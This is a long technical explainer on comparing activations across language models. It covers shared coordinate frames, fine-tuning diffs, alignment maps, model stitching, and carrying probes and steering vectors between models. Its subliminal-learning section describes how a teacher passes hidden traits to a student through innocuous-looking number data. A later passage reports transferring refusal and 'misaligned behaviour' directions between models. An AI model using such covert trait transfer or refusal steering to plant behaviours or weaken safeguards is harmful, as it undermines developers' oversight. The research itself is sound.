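| Identical weights | All of it | Meaningful; any difference comes from the inputs |
| One checkpoint before and after fine-tuning | The checkpoint's frame, with some drift | Meaningful while the drift is small |
| Same initialisation, different data order | The random starting axes, with unknown drift | Computable, but each pair needs a test |
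| Different seeds | None that a raw comparison can use | Computable, but uninformative |
| Different widths or architectures | None | No subtraction or cosine if the widths differ; otherwise as for different seeds |

Even when two models have identical weights, their raw activations can be compared only if they come from the same place in the network. Two attention heads may both produce keys of 64 numbers, but the coordinates inside each head can be changed separately. Yao and colleagues therefore require an explicit map between activations read at two different places, even when the activations have the same length.

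Activations from models of different widths can't be subtracted from each other. If one has 768 numbers and the other 4,096, most of the second list has nothing to pair with, and padding the first with zeros pairs the coordinates arbitrarily. Researchers instead use fitted maps between the models or purpose-built tools. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) uses fitted maps to carry features between models of different sizes, and Anthropic likens one of the purpose-built tools to a programmer's "diff".

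### What a low raw cosine can't show

If two independently trained models are given the same sentence, one would expect the cosine between their raw activations to be near zero whether or not they represent the sentence differently. A cosine of 0.01 therefore doesn't show that they do.

In *d* dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated vectors is typically about 1/√*d* in size, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. About 95 per cent of such pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03.

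A randomly rotated copy of a model encodes the same information as the original, but the cosines between their raw activations have the same spread as those between unrelated models, so these cosines can't distinguish a perfect match from no match.

The raw FastText and Word2Vec vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01. The average rose to 0.86 when Moschella and colleagues instead described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words within each model.

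Independently trained networks do differ in real ways, but one has to align them before measuring the differences. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds and fitted a rotation between each pair. About 13 per cent reconstruction error remained. They also moved each network's output layer into the other networks' coordinates and, in all 20 ordered pairs, could identify its source network from its behaviour there. Comparing the raw activations would have mixed these differences with the arbitrary choice of axes.

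A high raw cosine can mislead too, because a few outlier dimensions can dominate it. The activations (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998, although only their first coordinates match. Subtracting each model's average activation before computing the cosine removes much of this effect. Another check is to compute the cosine for mismatched pairs, such as one model's activation for "dog" and the other's for "car". If matched pairs score no higher than mismatched ones, the raw cosine provides no evidence of a shared frame.

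### Autoencoders moved from base to chat models

Companies usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model that only continues text. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that this fine-tuning preserves the coordinate frame. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of the base model's residual stream and another on the same layer of the chat model, then applied each to the other model's activations. An autoencoder encodes and decodes activations along fixed directions, so it would fail even on a copy of its own model whose activations had been rotated.

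The test replaced the chat model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B, the loss was 1.70 with no replacement, 1.78 with the chat model's own autoencoder, 1.80 with the base model's, and 10.37 with the activations set to zero. The loss makes the two autoencoders look closer in quality than they are, since the base model's accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the activations and the chat model's own for 69 per cent. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

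These figures exclude activations with unusually large norms, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total and occur mostly at the first token. The borrowed autoencoders reconstructed these activations very badly. Training the base autoencoder on another 5 million tokens from the chat model fixed the problem, whereas training a new autoencoder used 800 million tokens.

On Gemma v1 2B, the autoencoders didn't transfer even with the outliers left out. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions. So we can't quite assume that a model and its fine-tuned version share a frame.

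### Reading what fine-tuning added

If fine-tuning leaves a model's coordinate system intact, subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's should show what the training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried this on 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. The base models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

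They ran both versions of each model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret this difference, they inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name a related word, and separately used it as a steering vector and read the generated text.

The differences were readable although the web texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. One of the models had been trained on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats, and its difference produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models up to five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning 91 per cent of the time. Without the results, the agent succeeded 39 per cent of the time, even with up to 50 questions.

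This is good evidence that the two models share a coordinate frame. If fine-tuning had rotated the residual stream, the average difference would mostly have reflected the rotation of the model's ordinary activations, which is unrelated to cats.

For five of the false-fact models in each of two families, Minder and colleagues also tried subtracting the base model's activations rather than the chat model's. The difference then included the effects of all the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent did about equally well.

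The method works less well for broader training. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace, and mixing enough ordinary text into the narrow data mostly removed it. The models may still have shared a coordinate frame in these cases, because an average keeps only what is the same for every text, while broad training may change different inputs in different ways. Jacob and Santiago trained sparse autoencoders on the individual differences between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and found them useful for understanding what had changed.

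### How much training breaks the frame

No study here gives a threshold, such as a number of training steps, beyond which raw comparison fails. The two Gemma cases suggest that any such threshold depends on the model. In Gemma 3 1B, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along a single direction with the base model's value. This did noticeable damage even along directions unrelated to the fine-tuning, which they attribute to a large divergence between the base and fine-tuned models. In Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama model, the same replacement along unrelated directions had almost no effect.

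Exchanging arbitrary activation components between two versions of a model is a practical way to test whether their raw activations can be compared. If the exchange does little harm, the versions still use those components in much the same way. The components must lie along directions the model uses, because replacing a component along a random direction changes little even when the versions differ. Minder and colleagues took their directions from differences between the base model's activations at random tokens.

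### Subliminal learning as a test of shared weights

In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model picks up a trait from another through data that has no visible connection to the trait. The effect seemed to require both models to start from the same weights, so it looked like a behavioural test of whether two models share a coordinate frame.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual design:

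1. A *teacher* model gets an instruction such as "You love cats" and continues thousands of lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. A *student*, usually a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

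In many cases, the student names the teacher's animal much more than it did before. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, this increase mostly did not occur when the student came from a different base model than the teacher.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explained the result with a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and learning to love cats moves the teacher's weights by Δ. For a small change, the teacher's output on any input then changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by

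η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · (η *J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η |*J*Δ|² ≥ 0

So whatever the input was, the student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly along that change unless *J*Δ is zero.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student both start with two weights of zero, and each responds to an input with the dot product of the input and its weights. A question about cats is the input (1, 0), and a list of numbers is (1, 1). Training on cats moves the teacher's weights to (0.3, 0.1), so it responds to the numbers with 0.4, while the student still responds with 0. The student then takes one training step to match the teacher's response to the numbers. With a learning rate of 0.5, this moves its weights by 0.5 × 0.4 × (1, 1), or (0.2, 0.2). The student's response to the cat question rises from 0 to 0.2, although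 it never trained on that question.

A student from another base model might encode the list of numbers as (0, 1) instead. The same step then moves its weights to (0, 0.2), and its response to the cat question stays at 0. Both students learn something about the numbers, but only the first shares the weights that connect the teacher's numbers to its preference for cats.

### The trait as a vector in the shared frame

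Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found the same alignment in the activations. They calculated how the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's residual stream on average, and how training on the numbers shifts the student's. Both shifts are measured from the same original model, so the raw cosine between them is meaningful. The cosine rose steadily during training, but stayed at about 0.1 for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

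The shift also affected behaviour. Resetting the student's component along the direction of the shift to the original model's value removed more than half of the trait.

The control value of 0.1 is several times what unrelated vectors would give in a space of thousands of dimensions, so 1/√*d* can be too low a baseline even in a shared frame. A control student is a better baseline because two shifts may overlap for reasons unrelated to the trait.

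Blank and colleagues then looked at why the effect is weak between models. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, each with its own vector for the same trait, and measured whether steering made text from a teacher with that trait easier for the steered model to predict. Steering helped most reliably when the teacher was the same model. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made the numbers from Qwen harder to predict. A vector for loving cats evidently also changes a model's predictions of numbers, in ways that differ from model to model.

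### Traits that cross between different models

Later experiments found some transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Llama student trained on them named cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, reports no transfer between models for the skill of counting letters. In one set-up, a student with the same base model as its teacher gained 32.5 percentage points. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control, although it could reach 80.9 per cent when trained directly on the task.

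The most systematic test is in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). It used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, which include versions with different initialisations and training data. For each kind of pair, the table shows how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

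| What teacher and student share | Pythia: students above all controls | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: students above all controls | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initialisation only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Training data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Different training data means the same texts in a different order for Pythia and different texts for OLMo. Transfer was statistically significant in every row. It also occurred between Pythia models of two sizes and between Pythia and OLMo, with median gains of 1.9 and 2.5 points.

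The Pythia results fit the idea that models with a common initialisation still share something after training on data in different orders. The OLMo results don't fit it, because a common initialisation helped no more than common training data. Pairs of models with a common initialisation therefore need a test of their own. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiment measured preferences rather than coordinates.

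Tang and colleagues also found that a set of published Pythia variants, released as having different initialisations, all had the same one. They therefore had to train new models for the comparison.

### Transfer without shared coordinates

Two unrelated models still have tokens in common, and a trait can pass between them through those tokens. Tang and colleagues built artificial number sequences that preserved only how often a biased teacher used each number first, with every number drawn independently. These sequences produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo. Such frequencies are available to any student, whatever its internal axes.

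A second experiment trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next words. The teacher's preference for an animal passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but almost none of it remained once the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison, which suggests that the transfer depended mostly on those names. Between copies of the same model, part of the effect remained without the names, though other words related to the animal may have carried it.

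*Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) reports another way that activations can become comparable, in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had one set of outputs for the digits and another set with no assigned meaning. The researchers trained a student network to match a teacher network's second set of outputs, using only random noise as input. The student could then recognise digits, even when the researchers had given its hidden layers new random weights or a different architecture. When they randomised its digit outputs instead, accuracy fell to chance.

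This can work because the two networks share output weights. Suppose both read their final activation with the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the teacher's activation is (0.8, 0.6), its outputs are 0.8 and 1.4, and the only activation that gives the student the same outputs is also (0.8, 0.6). A student that matches the teacher's outputs must therefore use the teacher's coordinates at that layer, even if the two networks' earlier layers are unrelated. With only one output vector, many activations would give the same output, and in the experiments more outputs did help. Independently trained language models don't have this advantage, because each learns its own unembedding.

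Failed transfer doesn't prove that two models have different coordinate frames. Tang and colleagues trained copies of the same Pythia checkpoint on numbers generated by other copies. Transfer was weak at early checkpoints and rose sharply at later ones, even though the teacher and student started from identical weights every time.

The training method also affects transfer. Nief and colleagues found no transfer between copies of Llama 3.1, and none in other models when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in Pythia when they trained all the weights. Changing the prompt can also hide the effect. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt it had trained on, and 12.9 per cent with an empty one.

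Subliminal learning is therefore no longer a reliable test of whether two models share coordinates, because a trait can pass between models that don't share them and can fail to pass between models that do. The gradient argument still explains why shared weights make transfer easier, and the largest effects from training on numbers occur in students that share the teacher's base model.

### A checklist for raw comparisons

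- **Find out where the weights came from.** One model should be a fine-tuned version of the other, or both should come from the same checkpoint. Equal width, similar answers and the same training data are not substitutes.
- **Check that nobody has rewritten the coordinates.** A rotated or compressed copy can behave like the original and still have different axes.
- **Compare the same place on the same input.** The layer, token position and prompt format should all match.
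- **Look for a baseline.** For cosines between activations, this can be mismatched inputs after subtracting the averages. For changes caused by fine-tuning, it should be a model trained in the same way on neutral data.
- **Don't read a low cosine as disagreement.** For independently trained models, it becomes informative only after someone has fitted an alignment map or described both models relative to shared anchors.
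- **Be careful with vectors inserted from another model.** If there is no fitted map, a change in behaviour shows little unless random vectors of the same length fail to produce it.

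## Fitting a map from one model's space to another's

Independently trained models share no coordinate axes, so researchers compare them by fitting an *alignment map*. They run both models on the same inputs, fit a map from one model's activations to the other's, and test it on inputs not used in the fit.

For *n* inputs, let the rows of a matrix *X* be model A's activations and the rows of *Y* be model B's, in the same order. Subtracting the average of each column *centres* the activations, which removes any constant shift between the two spaces. The fit then looks for the matrix *W* that makes

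‖*XW* − *Y*‖²

as small as possible, where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries. A common score on the held-out inputs is *R*². It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a map that does no better than always predicting B's average activation, and negative for one that does worse.

### Finding the best rotation

*Orthogonal Procrustes* is the version of this problem in which the map has to be a rotation *Q*. Because a rotation doesn't change lengths, the error becomes

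‖*XQ* − *Y*‖² = ‖*X*‖² + ‖*Y*‖² − 2 tr(*Q*ᵀ*X*ᵀ*Y*)

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on *Q*, so the best rotation makes that trace as large as possible. The *singular value decomposition*, the same split that Muon applies to gradients, writes *X*ᵀ*Y* as a rotation *U*, a stretch Σ and a second rotation *V*ᵀ:

*X*ᵀ*Y* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ

The solution keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch, so *Q* = *UV*ᵀ. The trace equals tr(*V*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*U*Σ), which is the sum of the diagonal entries of the rotation *V*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*U*, each multiplied by one of the stretches. No entry of a rotation matrix can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when every diagonal entry is 1, as it is when *Q* = *UV*ᵀ.

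The method recovers the 90-degree turn between the toy models A and B. Since B is A turned about the origin, we can skip the centring to keep the numbers short. With "cat", "dog" and "car" as the three inputs, *X*ᵀ*Y* has the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). The entry 2, for example, is 1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.6) × (−0.6). This matrix splits into *U*, which is the identity, stretches of 2 and 1, and *V*ᵀ, which has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Since *U* is the identity, *Q* equals *V*ᵀ and sends each point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*). Fitting on "cat" and "dog" alone gives the same *Q*, which then sends "car" to (−0.8, −0.6), its position in B.

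Rotations align trained networks only approximately. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten small convolutional networks and ten larger ResNet18s trained on each of two sets of photographs. The researchers fitted rotations into a common space on some images and tested them on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the rotations accounted for 91 per cent of the variation on one set and 89 per cent on the other. They accounted for less in earlier layers and in ResNet18, so those networks differ by more than a rotation.

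The same solution works when the two models have different widths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) uses only as many directions as the data can match between the models. Its map rotates activations within that subspace and discards the components outside it.

### How flexible the map should be

| Map | What it assumes | Adjustable numbers in *d* dimensions | How it can mislead |
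|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Both models have the same axes in a different order | None, but *d*! possible orders | The best of many pairings can look good by chance |
| Rotation | Distances and angles agree | *d*(*d* − 1)/2 | It is arbitrary in directions the inputs don't cover |
| General linear | Each coordinate of B is a weighted sum of A's | *d*² | It can fit any *d* activations perfectly |
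| Affine | As above, plus a constant shift | *d*² + *d* | It can fit any *d* + 1 activations perfectly |

A permutation can't represent the rotation between A and B, because the rotation flips a sign as well as swapping the axes. A more flexible map avoids this failure but can also fit pairs that don't correspond.

Suppose the data wrongly match A's "cat" with B's "dog" and A's "dog" with B's "car". A general linear map fits both wrong pairs exactly. The error shows up only on the remaining pair, where the map sends A's "car" to (−0.07, −2.13) instead of to B's "cat" at (0, 1). A rotation can't fit the first two pairs, because "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.8 in A while "dog" and "car" have a cosine of 0 in B. But if the mix-up only swaps "cat" and "dog", a mirror image fits both words perfectly and puts "car" in the wrong place, at (1, 0), so rotations need held-out tests too.

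In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers and a general linear map about 16.8 million. Most studies of language models use *ridge regression*, which fits a linear or affine map while penalizing large weights, so that the map is less likely to fit noise.

### Scoring similarity with CCA and CKA

Two popular scores summarise how well a pair of models match without reporting a map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of A's coordinates and a weighted sum of B's coordinates that rise and fall together as closely as possible across the inputs:

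ρ₁ = max corr(*Xa*, *Yb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of weights. The next correlation, ρ₂, comes from the best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The score is the average, sometimes weighted, of these correlations.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses the centred activations directly:

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

If B is a rotated copy of A, then *Y* = *XQ* for some rotation *Q*, and ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖ = ‖*X*ᵀ*XQ*‖ = ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖, so the CKA score is 1. Stretching some axes more than others generally lowers CKA, whereas no invertible linear map changes CCA.

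In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps can't distinguish between representations when there are no more inputs than coordinates, unless some inputs' activations are weighted sums of others'. Suppose there are *n* inputs and both models have *n* coordinates. Without such weighted sums in either model, *X* and *Y* are both invertible, so *X*⁻¹*Y* is an invertible map that turns *X* into exactly *Y*. The score must therefore be the same for *X* and *Y* as for two copies of *X*, however different the models are. The same holds for wider models. CCA would therefore report a perfect match between two unrelated models with 4,096 coordinates each on 1,000 sentences.

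Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test for similarity scores. If two networks differ only in their random seed, each layer should score as most similar to its counterpart in the other network. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran this test on ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer.

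| Method | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96% | 35% |
| Error left after an affine fit | 93% | 25% |
| Error left after the best rotation | 19% | 18% |
| Weighted CCA | 13% | 8% |

Weighted CCA did no better than chance, which is 13 per cent with 8 layers to choose from and 8 per cent with 12. Linear CKA and the affine fit were accurate on the ResNets, but no method did well on the transformers, which makes a high score between two transformer layers hard to interpret.

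### Joining two networks

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's activations, which a similarity score doesn't show. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi used it to connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small added layer, training only that layer. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak developed the method further in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), and found that image networks trained from different seeds could be stitched at any layer with little loss of accuracy.

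*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by proving that kernel alignment, the kind of similarity CKA measures, bounds the error after stitching. Inferring strong kernel alignment from a low stitching error is much less safe, because the low error can have other causes.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that the added layer has to be flexible enough to convert between the two spaces without doing part of the task itself. The layer can be fitted by *direct matching*, which aims to reproduce the activations that the receiving network would have computed for the same input, or by *task loss matching*, which trains the layer to make the joined network give correct answers. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that a linear stitch needs only a least-squares calculation,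 while training can make the result unstable.

Balogh and Jelasity stitched networks to themselves and found a worse problem with task loss matching. Every layer should be most similar to itself, and with direct matching it always was. With task loss matching, this was true for only 64 per cent of layers in the ResNets and 24 per cent in the vision transformers. Between different networks, task loss matching picked the right layer 35 per cent of the time for ResNets and 10 per cent for vision transformers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already found that layers far apart in small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy if the sending layer came later than the receiving one. Both groups suspect that the added layer learns to produce activations that differ from the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer.

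In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched even clustered random noise into trained image networks. This is less surprising if each class has its own cluster. With ten classes, an affine map can send the cluster centres to any ten chosen points, provided the centres don't all fit in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. It can therefore move each cluster to where the receiving network assigns the right class, even though the noise contains no information about what the images look like.

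*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* criticizes standard stitching for not checking which changes to an input each network ignores. Two networks can rely on different cues, such as shape and texture, and still agree on the class. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) argues that a map can succeed by producing only a few activations that work for each behaviour, so its success doesn't show that the two networks do the task in the same way.

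### Moving an output layer

To move output layers between their digit classifiers, Truong and Phan fitted rotations between final activations of 512 numbers. Suppose *Q* rotates the centred activations of a donor network onto those of a recipient. If the donor's output layer has the weights *W* and the bias *b*, then in the recipient's coordinates it becomes

*W*′ = *WQ*

*b*′ = *b* + *W*μ(donor) − *W*′μ(recipient)

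where μ is each network's average activation. The first line is the rule that turned the "animal" probe from (3, −1) into (1, 3) in the toy example. The second corrects for the two averages that centring removed.

This conversion is exact only in the algebraic sense that the new layer gives the donor's original outputs on the donor's own activations, converted to the recipient's coordinates. On the recipient's activations for new images, its outputs differed from the donor's by 12 to 19 per cent, depending on the pair.

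That error had to come from real differences within the dimensions the two networks share, not from directions the fit left undetermined. Truong and Phan fitted the rotation on 1,000 images, but the activations in the three networks they checked varied along only 45 to 50 of the 512 dimensions. In the remaining dimensions, many different rotations fit the data equally well, and the software returns one of them arbitrarily. When they kept the determined part of *Q* fixed and replaced the rest with random rotations, the outputs didn't change.

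Truong and Phan identified each layer's source from its average outputs for each digit. When they used only its accuracy on each digit, they were right 25 per cent of the time, the chance rate with four candidates. They didn't test whether a transplanted layer keeps its character after the recipient is trained further.

Checking for undetermined directions would matter more in a language model. Fitting a map on 1,000 inputs in a 4,096-dimensional space leaves at least 3,097 dimensions undetermined, and a steering vector might lie partly in them.

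### Carrying probes and steering vectors

Steering vectors and probes change differently when the coordinates change, so they also need different maps between models. If a matrix *M* maps A's activations to B's, a steering vector *v* becomes *Mv*. To use A's probe *w* on B, we map B's activations back to A with a reverse map *N* and score them there:

*w* · (*Nh*) = (*N*ᵀ*w*) · *h*

The probe's weights in B are therefore *N*ᵀ*w*. If the models have different widths, *N* can't be the inverse of *M*, so it has to be fitted separately.

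An affine map's constant shift should be left out when moving a steering vector, because it cancels in any difference between two activations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) instead adds the shift when moving a steering vector from a small model to a large one, so even a zero vector would push the large model in some direction.

Chen and colleagues trained affine maps in both directions between pairs of models from the same family, with a penalty that made each map nearly undo the other. They also fed the smaller model's mapped activations into the larger model, which completed the computation. With GPT-2, the loss on ordinary text was 3.07 for the small model, 2.77 for the medium one and 3.08 for the combination, about the same as the small model alone. With Gemma-2, it was 2.52 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 2.36 for the 9-billion-parameter one and 3.28 for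 the combination, worse than either model alone.

Probes transferred between two small Pythia models were about as accurate as probes trained on the receiving model. Transferred steering vectors for making Gemma answer in another language worked about as well as Gemma's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. They worked better for more common languages. Transferred vectors for following formatting instructions worked less well.

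Chen and colleagues also transferred an entire sparse autoencoder from the smaller model to the larger one. They mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applied the autoencoder and mapped the result back. The transferred autoencoder reconstructed the activations much less accurately than one trained on the larger model, but using it as a starting point for further training saved roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the computation at high levels of accuracy.

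One can also fit the map on the vocabulary instead of activations. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) used least squares to map one model's unembedding vectors onto another's. In most cases, steering vectors moved from 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as the original vectors did.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probes and steering vectors on the same Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did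 worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring scale. The receiving models' probes scored almost perfectly, and at that level a probe can lose much of its separation between true and false answers while its score barely drops. Carried probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of the separation, and by that measure they beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also predicted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering.

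The choice between *M* and *N*ᵀ made a large difference. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the forward map, which is meant for steering vectors, the probes kept between −10 and 17 per cent of their above-chance performance. A rotation avoids this mistake because it transforms probes and steering vectors in the same way. For probing, it did about as well as the correct ridge map in 10 of 12 cases, but it was clearly worse for the sentiment probes carried into Gemma.

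### The inputs used to fit the map

The largest test so far suggests that many failed transfers come from fitting the map on the wrong inputs. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They transferred a direction that makes a model refuse harmless requests, a direction that scores how correct an answer is, and a sentiment probe. The table shows the effect of each transferred direction as a share of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. ARC and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests.

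| Direction | Map fitted on ordinary questions | With unlabelled examples of the task added | Map fitted on maths problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 54% | 102% | 2% |
| Correctness, ARC | 16% | 88% | −66% |
| Correctness, TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% | 15% |

The sentiment probe was right 82 per cent of the time with the first map and 90 per cent with the second, about the same as the receiving models' own probes. Sixteen harmful and 16 harmless requests were enough to raise the refusal figure from 54 to 102 per cent.

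Ridge regression explains this pattern. If B's activations are a linear function of A's, and A's activations vary by a total of *s* along some direction, the map shrinks that direction to *s*/(*s* + λ) of its correct length, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a direction with *s* = 99 keeps 99 per cent of its correct length, while one with *s* = 0 is mapped to zero. Activations on maths problems presumably vary very little along the refusal direction.

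The ARC result was poor even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to activations for a question followed by a candidate answer, and none of the ordinary inputs contained a candidate answer. A map can therefore fail on a topic covered by its fitting data if the prompts have a different form.

This also explains why maps do badly outside their own subject. Maps fitted on one subject had an average *R*² of 0.48 on new questions from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine subjects averaged 0.47, so the models could correspond well in every subject even though a map fitted on one subject fails on the others.

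A refusal direction built in the receiving model from the same 32 requests achieved 97 per cent of the full effect, so there was little practical reason to transfer one. For ARC, the transferred direction was as useful as about 25 labelled questions, which would save some work if labels are hard to get.

### Controls for a flexible map

Carried vectors don't always do better than random ones. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Syed carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. It changed the models' behaviour only about as much as random directions did. In Armstrong and colleagues' own experiments, random source directions passed through the same kind of map produced almost none of the refusal effect and left the sentiment probe close to chance, so the effects they found were specific to the directions they carried.

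A transfer test also requires the receiving model's own vector to have a clear effect. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a study by Agarwal reported success rates of 71.0 per cent for carried vectors, 68.0 per cent for the models' own vectors and 65.7 per cent for the baseline. The advantage of the carried vectors wasn't statistically significant. Since the models' own vectors hardly beat the baseline, the experiment couldn't have shown much about whether vectors transfer.

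Murphy and Brostow tested 56 pairs of language models from different families, combining several controls. They used the J-lens, which gives each word an inner-layer vector that makes the model more likely to output that word. They fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's on 6,000 words, then steered with 300 other words. None of the 300 shared a stem with the 6,000, so fitting on "dog" couldn't help with "dogs". They then compared how the rotated vector and the receiving model's own vector changed the probabilities of about 2,500 other words.

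In late layers, the correlation for these changes was 0.72 using a rotation and 0.78 using a more flexible ridge map, so the rotation achieved 92 per cent of the ridge map's correlation. Shuffling the word pairs before fitting the rotation reduced the correlation to zero or slightly below. Most of the ridge map's advantage came from rescaling, since a rotation combined with each model's own variances reached 0.77 without further fitting between the models.

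They also gave the inner blocks of ten models new random weights while keeping the trained unembeddings. Linear CKA between models from different families was still 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the fully trained models. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the unembeddings and would appear even if the inner blocks had learned nothing.

A transferred vector can pass such controls and still not match the receiving model's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker mapped sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen into Gemma, where their cosines with Gemma's own sentiment vector were −0.17 and −0.02, no better than for vectors made from shuffled labels. The mapped vectors still had about 70 per cent of the steering effect of Gemma's own. Gemma's vector separates positive from negative reviews only slightly better than chance, so most of its length probably lies along directions unrelated to sentiment,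 where the mapped vectors can differ from it without losing their effect.

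## Describing a point by its similarity to reference inputs

Each fitted map connects only one pair of models. Moschella and colleagues proposed an alternative that requires no fitting between models. They describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called *anchors*:

1. Choose *k* inputs as anchors and put them in a fixed order.
2. Run each model on the anchors and store the activations *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ.
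3. For any other input, replace the activation *h* with the list of its cosines to the stored ones.

The result is a *relative representation*:

*r*(*h*) = (cos(*h*, *a*₁), cos(*h*, *a*₂), …, cos(*h*, *a*ₖ))

Suppose the anchors are "cat" and "dog". In model A, "car" has a cosine of −0.6 with "cat" and 0 with "dog", so its relative coordinates are (−0.6, 0). Its raw coordinates are different in model B, but the cosines are the same, so its relative coordinates are too. In both models, "cat" becomes (1, 0.8) and "dog" becomes (0.8, 1). The raw "animal" probe failed when we moved it from A to B, but a probe that adds the two relative coordinates gives 1.8 for both "cat" and "dog" and −0.6 for "car" in either model.

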